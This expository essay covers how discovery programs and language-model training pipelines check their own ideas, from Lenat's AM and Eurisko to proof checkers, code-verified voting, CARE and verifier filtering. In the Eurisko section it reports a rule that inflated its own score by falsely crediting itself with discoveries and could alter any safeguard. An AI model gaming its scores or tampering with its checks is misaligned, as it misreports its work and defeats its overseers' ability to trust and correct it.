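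Lenat agreed with the moral, though he wished they had criticized someone else's program. He admitted to some sloppiness and said that the 243 published rules corresponded to about 150 rules in the code, some of them very large. He maintained that he had described the program's overall control correctly but had described the individual rules too vaguely.

Lenat later gave a less flattering explanation of AM's success. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, he and Brown give the crucial role to representation, the form in which a program writes down its concepts. LISP has its roots in mathematics, so many mathematical ideas have very short definitions in it, and a small change to one definition often produces another mathematical idea. AM was exploring short LISP programs, and Lenat came to think it "much more like a fluke" that so many of them meant something. As the definitions grew to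 half a page, more of the changes produced nonsense.

AM's success is therefore rather weak evidence that it evaluated ideas well, because even a program that evaluates them poorly will do well if many of the ideas it evaluates are good.

### The rule that took the credit

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, was designed to invent heuristics as well as concepts. He had expected this to be straightforward because heuristics, like AM's concepts, were LISP code that AM's methods could alter. But the resulting rules were nearly always useless or worse. The code for a heuristic averaged about 60 lines, and LISP had no special connection with heuristics that would make a random change meaningful.

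In one case, Eurisko replaced an "and" with an "or" in the part of a rule that tests whether the rule might be relevant. The new version passed this test much more often but was actually relevant no more often than before. Over six years, Lenat divided the heuristics into many small, specialised parts, reducing the average piece of code to three lines. Altering these parts produced useful rules much more often.

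Eurisko scored the worth of every rule from 0 to 1,000. One of the first rules it invented soon reached 999, but when Lenat examined it, he couldn't see what it was doing so well. The rule had earned its score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture.

The conjectures may have been good, but the record of where they came from was false, and Eurisko used that record to decide which rules to trust. Lenat found such tricks hard to prevent because the rules could alter any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually made a small part of the code that the rules could not alter.

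Protecting the code stops a program from tampering with its scores, but the scores can still be wrong. Another of Eurisko's new rules was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. Luckily, that rule was one of the first heuristics Eurisko deleted.

Lenat also checked the rules himself. Eurisko usually ran overnight, and each morning he removed the heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. This outside check depended on his taste, and it could have removed good rules that he didn't understand.

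### What a war game can confirm

One of Eurisko's best results came from a task with winners and losers, the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron war game. Each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, following more than a hundred pages of rules. Eurisko spent about 1,300 hours of computing designing fleets, simulating battles between them and looking for differences between winners and losers.

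In 1981, most players entered about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them small, slow and heavily armoured. In a typical first exchange of fire, Eurisko lost about 15 ships and its opponent lost about 5, which left the opponent with 15. After five exchanges, the opponent had none. Eurisko won the national tournament, although nobody involved with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a different fleet. Lenat thought he deserved about 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and that neither could have won alone.

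The tournament is good evidence that these fleets could win the game, because the result didn't depend on how Eurisko or Lenat rated them. It provides almost no evidence about real naval warfare. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit left 100, which was still enough. As Lenat says, the program had found loopholes in the rules that had little application to real ships.

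The results of a simulated test don't depend on the program's opinion, but any such test can only check a conjecture against the rules built into the simulator. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat (1983) imagines a program that studies physics by experimenting in a simulator built on Newton's laws. However many experiments it runs, it can only rediscover Newton's physics, because nothing in the simulator behaves as Einstein's theory predicts.

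### Two random facts and a critic

Language models make it much easier to produce ideas in every field, including those with no simulator. The writer Gwern Branwen proposes a way to do this in *LLM Daydreaming*, an essay that asks why the language models of the time had not made a major breakthrough. One possible reason is that they work only when someone gives them a task, whereas people's minds also wander. The essay suggests a "day-dreaming loop":

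1. A program picks two facts at random from a store.
2. A language model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. A critic, also a language model, scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program adds the best results to the store, where it can combine them with other facts later.

The loop might repeat Swanson's discovery about fish oil if it were given the two findings he connected, but it would have to go through a great many useless pairs first. The essay estimates that this could cost up to about 20 times as much as ordinary use, with the human brain as a very rough guide. According to the essay, the loop should work because judging is often easier than producing, as when someone laughs at a pun they couldn't have made up.

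However, none of the critic's three scores measures truth. A false idea can be surprising, well argued and easy to turn into an experiment. The essay says the search may be "dangerously self-adversarial" and that its results may need outside review before the program stores them. The more pairs the loop tries, the more chances it has to find a bad idea whose flaws the critic doesn't detect.

The essay reports no test of the loop, but a hypothetical example can illustrate the size of the problem. When Eurisko searched for new electronic devices, about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. Suppose day-dreaming has the same success rate, and the critic accepts 90% of good ideas and 2% of bad ones.

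| Stage | Good ideas | Bad ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 20 | 9,980 |
| Accepted by the critic | 18 | 200 |
| Also accepted by an independent check that is equally accurate | 16 | 4 |

The critic correctly judges 98% of the ideas it sees, but only 8% of those it accepts are good. If the loop later combined two accepted ideas at random, the chance that both were good would be less than 1%. A second, independent check would raise the share of accepted ideas that are good to 80%. Asking the same critic again would help much less.

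### Proof checkers

Mathematics has an unusually reliable second check. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier results, no matter how plausible the proof looks. Checking a proof usually takes little computing, but finding one and writing it out in full can take a great deal.

Some systems pose their own conjectures and use a proof checker to learn from them. Minimo, which Gabriel Poesia and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts with only the axioms of a subject and trains a language model to propose statements and guide the search for proofs. STP, built by Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma in 2025, starts with a model already trained on a lot of mathematics and has it pose new statements related to known theorems. The model tries to prove each statement several times, then trains on the proofs that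 pass the checker.

Both systems favour conjectures that are hard for the current prover but not impossible. The prover learns little from a statement it proves every time, and has no proof to learn from if it never proves one. As the prover improves, the conjectures have to get harder. On LeanWorkbook, a large collection of formal problems, STP proved more than a quarter of the statements, about twice as many as the best earlier method.

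Requiring a proof that passes a checker prevents the errors that wrong votes cause in majority-vote training, because a false statement won't normally have such a proof. But a true theorem can still be worthless. For example, a program could prove that n + 0 = n, then that n + 0 + 0 = n, and so on for ever. Favouring difficult statements excludes these, but a statement can also be difficult just because it is long and complicated.

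The formal statement may not mean what its reader thinks. In Lean, 2 − 3 = 0 is a theorem if the numbers are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because Lean's subtraction on them stops at zero. The proof is correct, but someone who read the statement as ordinary arithmetic would believe something false. A statement can also be true because its conditions are impossible to meet. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" has a valid proof, since there are no such primes. Someone has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, because the proof checker has only the formal statement.

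A proof checker also can't evaluate a conjecture that no one has proved. A system that kept only what it could prove would have discarded Goldbach's conjecture, the most interesting thing AM found. AM could keep a promising conjecture without establishing whether it was true, which makes sense if the program labels the conjecture as unproved and doesn't use it as a theorem.

### Giving tested answers more votes

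Most maths questions aren't written in a formal language, but a program can often check the calculations in an answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds such a check to majority-vote training, which can otherwise reward a popular wrong answer. The model still writes 64 solutions to each question. A language model acting as a verifier turns the reasoning in each solution into a short Python program, runs it and compares the output with the solution's answer. If they match, the solution gets extra votes.

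Suppose five solutions give the answer 12 and three give the correct answer, 15. In an ordinary vote, 12 wins. If the code confirms two of the solutions that give 15 and none of the others, and each confirmed solution counts as five votes, then 15 wins by 11 votes to 5. Unconfirmed solutions still count as one vote each, so an answer isn't discarded just because its reasoning was hard to turn into code.

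The table gives the percentage of single answers that were right after training with each kind of vote.

| Model | AIME 2024, plain votes | AIME 2024, code checks | MATH-500, plain votes | MATH-500, code checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 | 20.8 | 73.0 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.5 | 4.1 | 63.2 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4 | 40.0 | 88.4 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.5 | 8.3 | 40.0 | 42.2 |
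| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.3 | 17.1 | 61.6 | 63.3 |

Many of these gains are smaller than the variation between runs. Still, accuracy was higher with code checks for every model on both tests, and on a third set of competition problems, which would be unlikely if the checks made no difference. They helped more on problems the model more often got wrong. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 95.0% to 95.2% on the easiest MATH-500 problems and from 47% to 49% on the hardest.

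Verification adds a moderate amount of computation. The verifier can generate up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) for each solution, compared with 2,560 for the solution itself, and running a short program takes little time.

The weak point is the translation into code. Python will do the arithmetic correctly, but a language model writes the program and bases it on the solution it is supposed to be checking. Suppose the question is how many two-digit numbers are multiples of 7, and a solution counts 7, 14, 21 and so on up to 98 and answers 14. The right answer is 13, because 7 has only one digit, but a program that follows the same reasoning will also get 14. Code is therefore better at catching slips in calculation than misunderstandings of the question, which many solutions are likely to share. A verifier that wrote its program from the question alone would be more independent,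 though it could misread the question too.

### Buying a few correct answers

When code can't check an answer, a person may be able to supply the correct one, but this costs money. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the questions on which a correct answer would help most. They first trained three Qwen3 models on maths, using majority votes as pseudo-labels, and the training eventually collapsed. It remained stable when they left out the questions with wrong pseudo-labels, so those labels seem to have been the main cause of the collapse.

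They then measured how much each correction would change the training. The training algorithm gives every solution an advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for that question, divided by the standard deviation. The value of a gold label is the distance between two lists of advantages, one based on the gold label and the other on the majority vote:

value = √(sum of the squared differences between the two advantages of each solution)

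Suppose a model writes five solutions and three of them agree on an answer.

| Solutions that are actually right | Value of the gold label |
|---|---|
| The three in the majority | 0 |
| None | 2.2 |
| One of the other two | 4.0 |
| Both of the others | 4.5 |

Gold labels are most worth buying for questions that the model can sometimes answer correctly but on which a wrong answer wins the majority vote. The label then makes training reinforce the right answer instead of the wrong one. If the majority is already right, the label changes nothing and the money is wasted. If no solution is right, the label gives them all the same reward, so the question has no effect on the model, and leaving the question out would have had the same result for free.

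Training produced larger gains when the researchers chose questions by this value than with any other method they tried. Training still collapsed with the other methods, including random selection.

Calculating the value requires the gold label, though, so it can't help anyone decide whether to buy one. Wang and colleagues therefore trained two small classifiers to estimate it from the model's activations, the lengths of its solutions and how its answers were distributed. One classifier estimates the chance that the majority is right. For the more doubtful questions, the other estimates how many of the outvoted solutions are right. The method, called CARE, then handles the questions in three ways:

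- It keeps the majority's answer for the questions that look most reliable, and gives those it is less sure of less influence.
- It buys gold labels for the doubtful questions with the highest estimated value.
- It drops the rest.

With gold labels for 20% of the questions, CARE consistently did better than majority votes alone on maths and logic problems, and closed much of the gap to training with gold labels for every question. It also uses each label it obtains to train the classifiers as it goes.

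CARE obtains labels only for questions where its classifier rates the model's answer as unreliable. If the classifier classifies a confident misconception as knowledge, CARE will keep training the model on it, and the labels may not expose the error because they cover other questions. Spending part of the labeling budget on a random sample of the questions rated reliable would be one way to find out how often those ratings are wrong.

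Needing four-fifths fewer labels saves a lot of work when each one takes a mathematician a few minutes. For a scientific hypothesis, a single label might require an experiment, and no answer may be available until someone runs it.

### Filtering what the next model learns

Models also learn from text that earlier models wrote. If each generation trains only on the output of the last, rare things tend to disappear and mistakes accumulate, a process known as model collapse. Suppose a fact comes up once in every 1,000 documents that a model writes. In a sample of 1,000 documents, the chance that it never comes up is

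0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so there is more than a one-in-three chance that the next model won't encounter it at all. If that model never mentions the fact, later ones can't learn it from its output.

One defence is to check the output and train only on what passes. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found in 2024, through a mathematical analysis and experiments on calculating eigenvalues and summarising news, that even an imperfect verifier can prevent model collapse. What matters is how well it separates good examples from bad. If 60% of a model's answers are right, and the verifier accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, then

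share of accepted answers that are right = (0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.8

This filtering halves the share of wrong answers from 40% to 20%, but also discards 40% of the data. However, a verifier that always accepts a particular misconception will never remove it, even as it removes many other mistakes. After several rounds, the model could have few errors left except the ones it shares with its verifier.

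Filtering can't restore what the model has stopped producing. A verifier with perfect medical knowledge could remove every false statement about a rare disease, but if the model no longer wrote anything true about that disease, a model trained on the filtered text would learn nothing about it. Someone would have to add text from another source.
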